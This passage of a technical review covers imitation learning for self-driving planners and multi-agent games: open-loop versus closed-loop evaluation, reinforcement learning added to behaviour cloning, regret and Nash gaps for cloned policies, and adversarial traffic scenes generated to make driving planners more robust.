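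With the parked car, adding the penalties to the shifted examples did not help on its own. M2 hit the car in 12 scenarios and M1 in nine. This small difference could be chance, though it fits the contradiction described above, since M2 was still trained at full weight to copy paths that ended in a collision. M3 was no better than M1, but M4 passed the car in 18 of the 20 scenarios. M4 may have done better because dropout removes the conflict between the two losses completely in half of the bad examples, whereas halving the imitation weight, as in M3, leaves some conflict in all of them. M4's two collisions don't give a general crash rate, because some scenarios began at speeds that left too little time to steer around the car.

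M3 slowed down properly behind a slow car in all 20 scenarios, but M4 did so in only 17. In the two cases with the greatest difference in speed, M4 tried to go around the slow car and grazed the left edge of the road. M0 never hit the slow car, although it stopped completely and got stuck in a quarter of the scenarios. Its lack of collisions here is less surprising than its other results, because careful drivers often slow down behind other cars, so the recordings presumably contained plenty of examples.

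No other driver behaved badly in these tests, since the parked car never moved and the slow car kept a constant speed on a straight road. The tests therefore covered recovery from the network's own errors and ordinary avoidance, but not what M4 would have done if the slow car had suddenly swerved. The training was similarly limited, because every artificial collision came from moving Waymo's own car. A network trained this way may learn to avoid overlapping with other vehicles, which could help in any near-collision, but its training included no near-collisions caused by another driver.

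M4 also drove a real car, handling stop signs and turns, but Bansal and colleagues did not yet consider it fully competitive with conventional planning software. It couldn't do U-turns, had trouble merging at T-junctions and was sometimes too aggressive in unfamiliar situations. They expected that highly interactive driving would require exploration in simulation, possibly with reinforcement learning, and that this would mean simulating the other drivers too.

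### A better score for the worse driver

Bansal and colleagues also ran an open-loop test on 10,000 examples of expert driving, measuring the distance between the positions the network predicted and those the expert reached. M0 made smaller errors than M4, even though it drove far worse.

M0 was trained on almost exactly what this test measures, while M4 spent part of its training learning to avoid collisions and road edges that never came up in the test. The test also returns the car to the expert's position before every prediction, so the network never has to correct its previous error. A path that differs from the expert's counts as wrong even if it is equally safe. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes this problem as common in open-loop scoring.

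The result changed when the researchers also shifted the car in the test examples. M0 made larger errors than M1, which had trained on shifted examples. An open-loop test can therefore expose a missing skill if the test data include situations that require it. If developers filter the test data too, as in the junction example, prediction error may fall as the filter gets stricter, because calm driving is easier to predict.

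In current systems, too, a model can match human driving more closely and still score worse in closed-loop tests. *OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) started with a camera-based driving model and trained it further on human demonstrations. The model's average error over three seconds fell from 4.34 metres to 0.60, but its closed-loop score also fell, from 26.5% to 12.8%. In the paper's own method, the model drove in simulation while a second program, trained by reinforcement learning, supplied the right path from wherever the model ended up. This version had an error of 1.67 metres and a closed-loop score of 41.8%. Extra imitation improved both measures for a different starting model. The closed-loop score can also rise while collisions become more frequent. The first model caused collisions in 10.2% of scenes before any extra training and in 23.4% after the method that gave it the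 best score.

How well an open-loop test predicts closed-loop driving depends heavily on what it measures. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for several driving systems. Across seven of them, distance from the expert's path had a rank correlation of only −0.36 with the closed-loop score, where −1 would be perfect because lower error is better. With so few systems, that is too weak to distinguish from chance. Across eight systems, a score that checks planned paths for collisions, road edges and progress had a correlation of 0.90. But the system with the best collision record in the open-loop test came only fifth in closed-loop driving, because its cautious driving incurred penalties for slowness.

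Other evidence from Waymo points the other way. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models of increasing size on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, roughly 300 times as much as ChauffeurNet had. As they used more computing power for training, prediction error and the number of failures in closed-loop simulation both fell. They concluded that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance. They suggested that earlier studies had found otherwise because those studies compared models that differed in many ways at once, whereas their own models differed only in scale.

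This doesn't show that prediction error is a good way to judge curated data. M0 and M4 had the same design but different training examples and penalties, so comparing them is closer to what happens when developers change a filter. Baniodeh and colleagues also counted a scenario as failed if the car made much more or much less progress than the human driver had, so their closed-loop test partly measured how closely the car matched the human.

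### Adding rewards for the hardest scenarios

In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) took up the suggestion to use reinforcement learning. They used more than 100,000 miles of expert driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. To find the difficult segments, they trained a classifier to predict whether one of Waymo's planning programs would crash or nearly crash if it drove the segment again in simulation. They could then test each driving policy separately on the hardest 1%, 10% and 50% of segments.

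Their method, BC-SAC, trains a policy to maximise

$$G(\pi)+\lambda\,C(\pi).$$

$G(\pi)$ is the total reward the policy $\pi$ can expect to collect when driving in simulation, with later rewards counting slightly less. $C(\pi)$ is the ordinary behaviour-cloning term, which increases as the policy assigns higher probability to the experts' recorded actions, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The reward covers only safety. It is zero while the car keeps at least a metre from other vehicles and from the edge of the road, and it becomes negative as the car gets closer. At 0.4 metres from another vehicle, for example, it is −0.6. The policy learns from both terms in familiar situations, but mainly from the reward in situations the recordings don't cover.

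Lu and colleagues counted a segment as failed if the car hit something or left the road at any point. The table gives the failure rates on the hardest 1% of segments, for policies trained on the hardest 10% of the driving data.

| Method | How it learns | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Copies recordings | 5.79% |
| MGAIL | Imitates while driving in simulation | 4.21% |
| SAC | Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% |
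| BC-SAC | Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 2.59% |

The paper's headline figure of over 38% fewer failures compares BC-SAC with MGAIL, the stronger imitation method. Compared with plain cloning, the reduction is about 55%. *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving* (Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues, 2022) describes MGAIL. The learner drives in a simulator while a second network is trained to distinguish its driving from the human recordings, and the learner is trained to make them indistinguishable. Its training therefore includes the consequences of its own errors, but no explicit penalty for a crash. MGAIL's advantage over cloning suggests that this practice helps even without such a penalty, and BC-SAC's further advantage suggests that explicitly penalizing collisions also helps.

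The choice of training data mattered about as much as the method. A clone trained on all the data failed on 9.74% of the hardest segments. Training it on only the most difficult tenth of the data cut this to 5.79%, about two fifths fewer failures, with the same algorithm. Training on only the hardest 1% brought the rate back up to 7.66%, probably because too few examples were left. The demonstrators were expert drivers in every case. The clone improved because it trained more on how they handled difficult situations, which a filter for calm driving would tend to remove.

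Across all the test segments, including easy ones, BC-SAC failed slightly more often than MGAIL (2.81% against 2.45%). It also covered only 88% of the distance that the human driver had covered, while MGAIL covered about 97%. Some of BC-SAC's safety may therefore have come from driving less far.

The other road users in this simulation replayed their recorded movements, so they couldn't react to the car. Lu and colleagues examined 40 of BC-SAC's failures, and in 15 of them the car had left the human driver's path and another vehicle then ran into it. The same was true of six out of 40 failures for MGAIL. A real driver might have braked, so the replayed traffic makes some failures look worse than they would be on the road.

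### Simulated traffic that reacts

Much of the later work has tried to make simulated traffic react to the driving policy. Bronstein and colleagues had already tested their policy among reactive road users trained by imitation learning. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024), at Waymo and UCLA, used reinforcement learning to improve such road users, partly by making them collide less often. The resulting traffic is more realistic on average. It is also likely to be fairly polite, since it starts as a copy of ordinary drivers and then learns to avoid crashes, so developers who want reckless drivers have to add them deliberately.

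ChauffeurNet's shifted examples also have a direct successor in *SimScale* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025). Bansal and colleagues needed drawn boxes because they could not easily produce the camera view from a position the car had never occupied. *SimScale* reconstructed recorded scenes in three dimensions, moved the car by up to 2 metres sideways and 20 metres along the road, and rendered the new camera views. Other vehicles reacted to the moved car. To supply the correct response, the researchers either searched for a human manoeuvre that would return the car to the recorded route or used a rule-based planning program.

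Adding these scenes to 100,000 real ones raised a combined score for safety, progress and comfort by up to 8.6 points on a set of difficult scenes and 2.9 points on a broader set. The score kept rising as the researchers added more simulated scenes, even with no new recordings. The planning program's manoeuvres were more useful than the human ones, although they looked less like human driving. Unlike Bansal and colleagues, Tian and colleagues discarded shifted paths that ended in a collision, so their examples include recoveries from awkward positions but no crashes.

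Other groups rely less on demonstrations. *CLEAR* (2026) keeps a driving model trained by imitation and adds a second policy, trained by reinforcement learning, that adjusts the model's planned path and speed. *DriveZero* (2026) describes a planner that learned entirely by trial and error in simulated worlds, each starting from one of 922,703 recorded scenes. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that, in a test on 1,000 scenes, a driving policy had fewer collisions and completed more scenarios after practising inside a generated world.

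According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company no longer relies mainly on human driving either. It used to depend heavily on high-quality manual driving, but its fully autonomous mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage. Its driving system trains by reinforcement learning in a simulator. A separate model, the Critic, searches the autonomous driving for poor behaviour, and Waymo generates and trains on better alternatives to those episodes, which a filter for good driving would have deleted.

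Waymo also uses a generative simulator to create events that its cars have never recorded. The sample scenes in Waymo (2026) include a reckless driver leaving the road and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way. Later that year, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) called replayed recordings insufficient because the surrounding traffic is "completely indifferent to your actions". Its example is a vehicle that suddenly cuts across three lanes of a freeway, which Waymo wants to simulate with traffic that responds when its car brakes or swerves. A separate onboard system also checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and it can block a path that risks a collision.

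## Route advice when drivers disobey

In Tang and colleagues' route-advice problem, the app learns from an earlier version whose users followed its advice, but its own drivers disobey whenever another road suits them better. Unlike traffic replayed from a recording, these drivers can take advantage of the system they interact with.

The app acts as a mediator. At each step it recommends an action to each driver without knowing what any of them wants, and no driver sees what the others were told. Training by imitation can ensure that obedient drivers do about as well as before, but it is much harder to ensure that drivers have no more reason to disobey than before.

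### Two ways to score the new app

Let $\sigma_E$ be the old app's advice (the expert) and $\sigma$ the new app's. $J_i(\sigma)$ is the total reward that driver $i$ can expect over a trip of $H$ steps if everyone obeys $\sigma$, with each step worth between −1 and 1. The value gap is

$$\max_i\left[J_i(\sigma_E)-J_i(\sigma)\right].$$

This is how much the switch costs the driver who loses most from it, provided that everyone obeys.

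Now let driver $i$ follow a private rule $\phi_i$ for when to disobey, while everyone else obeys, and write that driver's expected total as $J_i(\sigma,\phi_i)$. The regret of the advice is

$$R(\sigma)=\max_i\max_{\phi_i}\left[J_i(\sigma,\phi_i)-J_i(\sigma)\right],$$

which is the most that any one driver could gain by disobeying alone. The regret gap is $R(\sigma)-R(\sigma_E)$, the increase in that temptation under the new app.

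As a made-up example, suppose every driver scores 10 with either app when everyone obeys, so the value gap is zero. A disobedient driver can score at most 10.5 with the old app, but can score 13 with the new one by leaving the motorway an exit early. Regret therefore rises from 0.5 to 3, a regret gap of 2.5.

Game theorists call advice with zero regret a correlated equilibrium. Such advice need not be good, because some games have several correlated equilibria with different payoffs. A new app could match the old one's regret and still leave everyone worse off.

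For a driver alone on the road, the two gaps are equal. The best route is equally good whichever app the driver ignores, so any difference in regret comes from the quality of the advice. With other drivers around, how much a driver gains by disobeying also depends on what the app tells the others.

### What the recordings leave open

Tang and colleagues split the gain from disobeying the new app into three parts:

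$$
\begin{aligned}
J_i(\sigma,\phi_i)-J_i(\sigma)={}&\underbrace{J_i(\sigma,\phi_i)-J_i(\sigma_E,\phi_i)}_{\text{difference between the apps after disobedience}}\\
&+\underbrace{J_i(\sigma_E,\phi_i)-J_i(\sigma_E)}_{\text{gain from disobeying the old app}}\\
&+\underbrace{J_i(\sigma_E)-J_i(\sigma)}_{\text{loss for obedient drivers}}
\end{aligned}
$$

In the motorway example, these are 2.5, 0.5 and 0, which add up to 3.

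The amount drivers could gain by disobeying the old app is fixed before training starts. If the new app copies the old one well, the loss for obedient drivers stays small, since the recordings cover the places they go. But the difference between the apps for disobedient drivers depends on what each would advise after a driver takes the wrong exit. If nobody took that exit in the recordings, copying them well doesn't usefully limit that difference.

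### A trip of 20 steps

The paper's proof uses a small game with two drivers, who each choose among three actions, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$. They share one reward, so whatever one earns the other earns too. With $H=20$, the game works like this:

- **The start, $s_0$.** The old app recommends $a_1$ to both drivers, which takes them to the lower road. If driver 1 chooses $a_2$ while driver 2 chooses $a_1$, they go to a fork, $s_1$.
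- **The fork, $s_1$.** If driver 1 again chooses $a_2$ and driver 2 chooses $a_1$, they reach the upper road. The old app would recommend $a_3$ to both here, which leads to the lower road even if one of them disobeys.
- **The lower road, $s_2, s_4, \dots, s_{38}$.** It pays nothing.
- **The upper road, $s_3, s_5, \dots, s_{37}$.** It pays 1 in each of its 18 states.

Obedient drivers go from $s_0$ to the lower road and never reach the fork. The new app copies the old one perfectly in every state they visit. It has no example from $s_1$, and in the proof it recommends $a_1$ to both drivers there. The value gap is still zero as long as everyone obeys.

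Now driver 1 chooses $a_2$ at the start, and the two drivers arrive at the fork. The new app recommends $a_1$ to driver 2, driver 1 chooses $a_2$ again, and they collect 18 points on the upper road. With the old app, driver 2 would have chosen $a_3$, and they would have taken the lower road and collected nothing. Regret is therefore 0 with the old app and 18 with the new one, entirely because the apps give different advice after driver 1 disobeys. For a trip of $H$ steps the regret gap is $H-2$, so on a 200-step trip it would be 198.

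More recordings of obedient drivers would not help, because those drivers never reach the fork, and even a billion trips would contain no examples from it. Letting the app practise in a simulator, as some of the driving systems did, would not be enough either. Practice could take it to the fork, but it still wouldn't learn what the old app would have advised there. Even DAgger would never collect the old app's advice at the fork if all the simulated drivers obeyed, because the app makes no mistakes that would lead there.

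Unlike the old app, the new one can't keep drivers on the recorded route, but in this example that harms no one. The drivers share their reward, so driver 1's disobedience makes both of them better off.

### Two remedies and what they cost

Tang and colleagues propose two training methods, MALICE and BLADES. The guarantees for both depend on $u$, as DAgger's does, where $u$ is here the most that a single wrong move can change any driver's total, even when someone is disobeying.

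MALICE works from recordings, but only if the expert visited every state with some minimum frequency $\beta$. It repeatedly simulates each way that a driver could disobey the current app and tracks where the drivers end up. It then gives more weight to recorded examples from places that disobedient drivers visit more often. If disobedient drivers spend 20% of their time at a junction where the recorded ones spent 1%, each example from that junction counts 20 times. Training then focuses on whichever kind of disobedience produces the largest weighted error.

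BLADES instead applies DAgger to the states that simulated disobedience reaches, so it needs an expert it can query. In the 20-step game, one answer about the fork would be enough. Developers who still have the old app could query it, whereas a human dispatcher would have to advise on a great many simulated trips.

The table compares the limits on the regret gap, leaving out constant factors. The numbers are for an imitation error $\varepsilon$ of 0.001, $u=5$, $H=20$ and $\beta=0.01$.

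| Method | What it needs | Limit on the regret gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Every state visited with frequency at least $\beta$ | $\varepsilon uH/\beta$ | 10 |
| MALICE | The same, plus simulated disobedience | $\varepsilon uH$ | 0.1 |
| BLADES | An expert who can be asked, plus simulated disobedience | $\varepsilon uH$ | 0.1 |

The hundredfold difference overstates MALICE's advantage, because $\varepsilon$ measures a different error in each row. For cloning, it is the average error on the recorded trips, while for MALICE it is the error after reweighting, which could be as high as 0.1 for the same clone. MALICE gives rare states more weight in training, but it doesn't add examples of them. A state with a frequency of 1% still appears only about 100 times in 10,000 recorded moments.

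A variant of the 20-step game shows that cloning can actually incur the larger penalty. In this variant, the expert sends drivers to the fork in 2% of trips. Suppose the clone gives the wrong advice in a tenth of its visits to the fork and makes no errors elsewhere. Its average error on the recordings is only 0.0001, because the fork accounts for one step in 20 on one trip in 50. A disobedient driver can go to the fork every time, which makes the regret gap 1.8.

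A minimum frequency of $\beta = 0.01$ is also very demanding, because frequencies add up to 1 and so at most 100 states can each have 1%. With 10,000 possible traffic situations, $\beta$ could be no higher than 0.0001, and the limit for cloning would be at least 10,000 times the one for MALICE.

Both methods also have to consider every way a driver might disobey. A driver with three actions can respond to the three possible recommendations in 27 ways at each state, so even ten states allow about 200 trillion combinations. Tang and colleagues leave practical versions of both methods to future work.

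### When the other player wants you to lose

*Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) moves the problem to two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. These games have no mediator, and a player who finds a situation the other wasn't trained for does real harm. The demonstrators play a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Regret is replaced by the Nash gap, which measures how much the trained players could gain by switching to the best reply to each other.

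Freihaut and colleagues also pointed out that an app could avoid the problem in the original example if it knew where every pair of actions leads. Recommending $a_3$ to both drivers at the fork is safe, because it returns them to the familiar lower road even if one disobeys. The researchers then constructed a zero-sum game in which this knowledge doesn't help, since each combination of actions leads to a different unfamiliar state.

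They proved that for any method that learns from a fixed set of recordings, there is a game of this kind where the Nash gap is at least $1/(1-\gamma)$. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes each step count slightly less than the one before. At $\gamma=0.95$ the minimum gap is 20, roughly what a player would lose by giving up one point per step for 20 steps.

Cloning's success depends on the same coverage ratio as for a single agent, except that the ratio counts visits to a state when one player attacks. In tests on a simplified seven-state version, cloning failed when the ratio was infinite, but when it was finite, cloning could do better than a method that queries the expert, while using less data.

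The requirement also applies outside imitation. *Rank Without an Oracle* (2026) reports that earlier research on learning games from stored data found that covering one set of strategies can be insufficient, and that the data also need to cover what happens when a single player switches strategy. A similar problem arises in games with very large numbers of players. *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (2026) found that an agent that copies the expert's actions can match the expert's reward and still be far from an equilibrium.

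### Good demonstrators deter the attacks worth recording

Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025) showed in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* that recordings can cover every sensible attack and still not be enough. Their example is a game with only three states. Player 2 chooses between a quiet state with zero payoff and a contest similar to matching pennies, in which each player secretly picks a side of a coin and the result depends on whether they match. The contest's payoffs favour player 1, so an expert in that role wins on average.

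Entering the contest against the expert would be a mistake for player 2, so the recordings never show it. A clone of player 1 therefore doesn't learn how to respond, and entering becomes profitable. The researchers proved that for any method limited to fixed recordings, some game of this kind leaves an expected Nash gap of at least $(H-1)/60$, where $H$ is the number of steps. That is only about 0.3 for 20 steps and 3.3 for 200, but no amount of data from the same players removes it.

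This result is a problem for anyone who selects skilled demonstrators. The better demonstrators are at punishing an attack, the less reason others have to try it, and the fewer examples of the punishment there are for an agent to copy.

The remedy again requires querying the expert, though later methods do so more efficiently. The 2025 work avoids looping over every kind of disobedience. Its first method, MAIL-BRO, uses an outside program to find the best attack on the current clone, then asks the expert how to respond in the states the attack reaches. Instead of using that program, MURMAIL trains a counterpart to reach states where the clone and the expert disagree. Under the proven limits, halving the Nash gap takes about 16 times as many queries with MAIL-BRO and 256 times as many with MURMAIL.

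MAIL-WARM reduces this to four times, which is the best possible rate. It puts the expert in one role and trains a series of explorers in the other, each rewarded only for reaching a particular state at a particular step. It records how the expert responds to them, then runs ordinary behaviour cloning on the recordings. The improvement comes from having the other player go everywhere it can, not from a better expert or copying method.

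Freihaut and colleagues tested this on a three-by-three grid where two players race to a corner. Cloning from equilibrium play left a Nash gap that stayed constant as the data grew. MAIL-WARM's gap shrank, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer queries than MURMAIL.

A single agent facing a hostile counterpart is in the position of one player in these games. It needs to know how the expert would respond to the counterpart's moves, including moves that would fail against the expert. Nothing in the single-agent setting corresponds to the mediator's private recommendations. The Nash gap is also calculated for an attacker who already knows the best reply to the clone, while a real attacker has to find it. The theory also assumes that demonstrators play an equilibrium, which is a strong assumption about ordinary drivers.

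### When copying is enough

Imitation is much safer in some games. In *Matching Multiple Experts*, Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) proved that a perfect copy of equilibrium play has a Nash gap of zero if the demonstrators visited every state. They also found that full coverage isn't needed when each demonstrator's strategy is the best one whatever the others do. Attackers facing a clone then do best by behaving exactly as the demonstrator in their own role did, so they gain nothing by steering the game into unfamiliar states.

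For $n$ players and a cloning error of $\varepsilon$, the Nash gap in such games is at most

$$\frac{2n\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With two players, $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $\gamma=0.95$, this is 1.6, while the largest possible gap is 40. Traffic rarely has this property, because whether a driver should pull out at a junction depends on whether the approaching driver will slow down.

Outside such games, we can infer little from a low imitation error about how exploitable the agent is. Bergerault and colleagues proved that, even when all the rules and payoffs are known, computing the smallest Nash gap compatible with a given error is at least as hard as finding an equilibrium, a problem with no known efficient method.

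### Learning from similar situations

The impossibility proofs treat each state as a separate entry in a table, so nothing the agent learned at one junction helps it at the next. A neural network can do better if an unfamiliar junction resembles one it has seen. Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) showed in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* that cloning can succeed with incomplete recordings if the model's description of states captures the right similarities.

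The researchers returned to the three-by-three race with three kinds of clone. One treated every state separately, and another used handmade descriptions such as the direction of the opponent and the goal. Both fitted the recordings perfectly but remained exploitable. The third, a small network with 262 parameters, reached a Nash gap of zero using the same kind of recordings, without querying the expert. The impossibility results therefore don't mean that every clone is exploitable, but the researchers note that suitable descriptions are hard to find in general.

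Larger networks did less well in board games. A network trained to clone perfect play remained exploitable even at noughts and crosses. For Connect Four, which has more than four trillion positions, the researchers used a program that plays perfectly as the expert. They trained one network by cloning and another with a method similar to MAIL-WARM. The networks moved first, and the first player can always win with perfect play.

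One opponent was built to exploit them. While it was losing, it chose randomly among moves that didn't lose immediately, to push the network into unfamiliar positions. Once a mistake by the network gave it a winning position, it played perfectly. The other opponents were versions of the perfect player with increasing randomness.

| Opponent | Clone wins | Network trained with expert queries wins |
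|---|---|---|
| Exploiter | 0% | 21% |
| Noise level 1 (least random) | 0% | 32% |
| Noise level 2 | 5% | 60% |
| Noise level 3 | 21% | 81% |
| Noise level 4 | 40% | 92% |
| Noise level 5 (most random) | 54% | 97% |

The clone never beat the exploiter, and it won only 54% of games against the clumsiest opponent, whose moves were close to random. So the missing examples hurt it against careless opponents as well as hostile ones. Expert queries helped against every opponent, though the better network still won only about one game in five against the exploiter.

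Viano and colleagues also asked whether the counterpart used in training has to explore deliberately or can move at random. On a five-by-five grid, random moves worked slightly better than deliberate exploration. They did badly in a game whose weak spot lay at the end of one particular sequence of moves, which a random player would need 128 attempts on average to find. An explorer that favoured moves it knew less about reached the weak spot, and the clone trained on those recordings was no longer exploitable.

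## Driving planners in traffic that behaves dangerously

Agents in those games became harder to exploit when they were also trained on the expert's replies to a counterpart that explored moves sensible players avoid. Driving researchers can do something similar in a simulator with a planner, the program that decides where a car will go. They steer other cars into the path of the planner's car, then train the planner on a way to escape.

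Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022) ran an early version of this test in *KING*. They used CARLA, a driving simulator whose background traffic follows simple rules and varies little. Their main planner, AIM-BEV, learned by copying a rule-based driver in this traffic. It received an accurate, map-like view from above, so poor perception could not explain its crashes.

### Steering other cars into a crash

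Each attack starts from an ordinary 20-second scene with one, two or four other cars near the planner's car. The attack program sets the steering and acceleration of these cars at 80 moments. It simulates the scene with the planner driving, then adjusts the settings to reduce the cost

$$\mathcal{C}=\phi_{ego}+\lambda\,\phi_{adv}+\gamma\,\phi_{road}.$$

$\phi_{ego}$ is the average distance between the planner's car and whichever other car stays closest to it, so reducing the cost pulls that car toward the planner's. $\phi_{adv}$ rises when the attacking cars get too close to one another, and $\phi_{road}$ rises when they approach the edge of the road. $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set the weights. The program repeats this until the planner's car crashes or the time runs out. The planner can brake or swerve in every repetition, so an attack has to work even when the planner reacts.

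To adjust the settings, the program calculates how a small change in steering would move the attacking car. It ignores how the planner would respond, because the next simulation will include that response anyway. With three minutes of computing per scene, the method caused a crash in 82.5% of scenes, compared with 68.3% for the best trial-and-error method. Including the planner's response in the calculation made each repetition slower and lowered the crash rate to 75.8%.

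Some of these crashes were unavoidable. Hanselmann and colleagues therefore gave each scene to a rule-based driver with exact information about every other car. They discarded the scenes where this driver could not avoid a crash, about a fifth of the total, and used its driving in the rest as demonstrations. The planner was still copying good driving, but the demonstrator now had to respond to cars that behaved badly.

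This produced about 300 usable scenes. The researchers kept a fifth of them for testing and trained AIM-BEV further on the rest. They also tested it on 82 short routes through busy junctions, where CARLA's hand-made scenarios send several vehicles into the junction at once.

| Further training | Crashes in held-out attacks | Crashes at hand-made junctions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 17.48% |
| Ordinary traffic only | 57.14% | 19.51% |
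| Dangerous scenes only | 28.57% | 6.10% |
| Both | 28.57% | 8.13% |

Training on the dangerous scenes cut the planner's crash rate from 100% to 28.57%, but in the ordinary-traffic control, training for longer on the original data also cut it to 57.14%. The attacking cars in the held-out scenes follow fixed paths timed to hit the original planner, so a planner that reaches the junction half a second later may avoid the crash without having learned anything about defence. The fairer comparison is between 57.14% and 28.57%, and by that measure the dangerous scenes still halved the crash rate.

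The junction scenes avoid this problem because nobody had designed them around AIM-BEV. Extra training on ordinary traffic didn't help there, but training on the mixture cut the number of routes with a crash from about 14 of 82 to about seven. The rule-based driver crashed on three. Training on dangerous scenes alone reduced crashes the most, but the planner completed less of each route. The mixture gave the best overall driving score.

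### Detecting a car and still hitting it

Many newer planners work directly from camera images, so they might crash because they failed to detect the other car. *NeuroNCAP* (2024) describes a closed-loop test that helps check for this. The test reconstructs real recorded scenes in 3D and puts the planner on a collision course with a vehicle that is stationary, approaching from the front or coming from the side. The scenarios are modelled on European crash-avoidance tests. Two leading planners failed badly even though they perceived their surroundings accurately.

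In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) measured how often perception was at fault when two camera-based planners, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, collided with another vehicle. They counted the vehicle as detected if the planner's perception picked it up at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 metres. DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions, and SparseDrive in 95.8%. A stricter or looser threshold changed these figures by only a few percentage points.

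DiffusionDrive handled most stationary vehicles well, but it crashed in half of the runs in which a vehicle came from the side. Perception was most reliable in those runs, so better cameras or detection software would have prevented few of the crashes.

However, detection here means only that the software located a vehicle. The analysis doesn't show whether the planner failed to predict that the vehicle would cross its path or predicted it but lacked a good response. In either case the fault lies in the planning part of the network, so Seyam and colleagues retrained only that part and left perception unchanged.

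They attribute the failures to a shortage of dangerous encounters in the training data. Both planners learned from nuScenes, a set of recordings from Boston and Singapore. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists its length as 5.5 hours. If difficult situations made up 0.03% of nuScenes, as they did in Waymo's search, it would contain about six seconds of them.

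### Fifty attacks with fifty escapes

Attacking a camera-based planner the way AIM-BEV was attacked would be very slow, because every change to the other car's path alters what the cameras would show and so requires new video. Generating a 5.4-second clip for six cameras takes about 1.4 hours on a graphics processor, and one attack needs about 60 such clips. Seyam and colleagues estimate that finding 50 scenes this way would take about 4,300 processor-hours.

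They avoided most of this work with a surrogate, a stand-in for the real planner that needs no images:

$$\hat{\pi}(b)=f_{head}(A_\theta(b)).$$

$b$ is a top-down description of the scene that includes the positions and recent movements of nearby vehicles, the lanes, and the car's own state and navigation command. $f_{head}$ is an exact copy of the part of the real planner that turns an internal summary of the scene into a path. $A_\theta$ is a small adapter that produces this summary from $b$ instead of from images. It has 0.83 million parameters, compared with about 90 million in each full planner.

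To train the adapter, the researchers ran the real planner on nuScenes and recorded both its internal summary $c$ and its planned path $\tau$. They then minimised

$$\lambda_f\lVert A_\theta(b)-c\rVert^2+\lambda_t\lVert\hat{\pi}(b)-\tau\rVert^2.$$

The first term makes the adapter's summary match the real one, and the second makes the resulting path match the real path. Because the surrogate contains the planner's own planning part, an attack on the surrogate should exploit weaknesses of that particular planner.

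On ordinary recordings, when a surrogate predicted a path that would hit something, the real planner's path did too in 60% of cases for SparseDrive and 67% for DiffusionDrive. This is much better than chance, since the real planners' paths lead to a collision in only about 1.5% of samples. But the surrogates missed more than 40% of the real planners' collisions, so the attacks probably missed some weaknesses.

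The search for attacks starts from a recorded scene and changes the steering and acceleration of one vehicle. It draws this vehicle towards the surrogate's planned path, timed so that the two meet. Other terms in the search objective keep the attacker on the road, clear of other traffic and within a real car's physical limits. The surrogate replans as the attacker moves, so the attack accounts for its reactions.

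Repeating such a search tends to find the same weakness. To get more variety, the researchers sorted attacks into a grid of 25 cells by the angle of approach and the gap in time at the point of contact. In each cell, they kept the attack that came closest to the planner's car, and then they kept the closest attack from each recorded scene. They didn't specify any type of attack in advance, but six types emerged, including cut-ins, head-on approaches and sudden braking in front. Most attacks on DiffusionDrive were cut-ins, while those on SparseDrive were more varied.

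A separate program then worked out how the planner's car should have responded. It held the attacker's path fixed and searched for a path for the car that stayed as far from the attacker as possible, kept to the road, avoided everyone else and still followed the route. The car had one second to react and then had to stay at least four metres from the attacker. In 15% of attacks no path achieved this, and the researchers discarded the scene. The escapes included braking, swerving, holding speed and accelerating past the attacker. Nobody had to demonstrate them, so the method doesn't need a human driver who has survived the same situation.

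Only the final 50 scenes for each planner needed full video. The search took about 30 processor-hours and the video another 70. In the finished scenes, the original SparseDrive hit the attacker in 32 of 50 and the original DiffusionDrive in 26. The planners could still learn from the other scenes, because the solved escape left as much room as possible.

Finally, the researchers trained each planner on a mix of ordinary driving and its 50 dangerous scenes. They repeated the dangerous scenes eight times, which brought them to about 13.6% of the training samples.

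### Recovery data compared with defensive data

Seyam and colleagues compared their scenes with three other sets of 50, using the same video generator and training procedure. One set contained only recoveries, much like ChauffeurNet's shifted examples, and no other vehicle attacked the planner's car. The table gives the collision rates in NeuroNCAP's closed-loop scenarios, averaged over three training runs for each retrained planner.

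| Scenes added to training | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recovery from the car's own displacement | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Near misses with the recorded driver's path | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Scripted threats with escapes | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Targeted attacks with solved escapes | 12.2% | 19.2% |

Recovery data lowered the collision rate by 4.2 percentage points for SparseDrive and 2.8 for DiffusionDrive, while targeted attacks with escapes lowered it by 15.8 and 18.3. DiffusionDrive's small gain from recovery data could be due to chance, since its results varied by several points between training runs, but every run with targeted attacks beat the original planner.

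This is the most direct evidence so far that learning to recover from its own errors does little to prepare a planner for dangerous drivers. Recovery data might still help more at a larger scale. This comparison used only 50 scenes, whereas *SimScale*, the work by Tian and colleagues that inspired it, used about 147,000.

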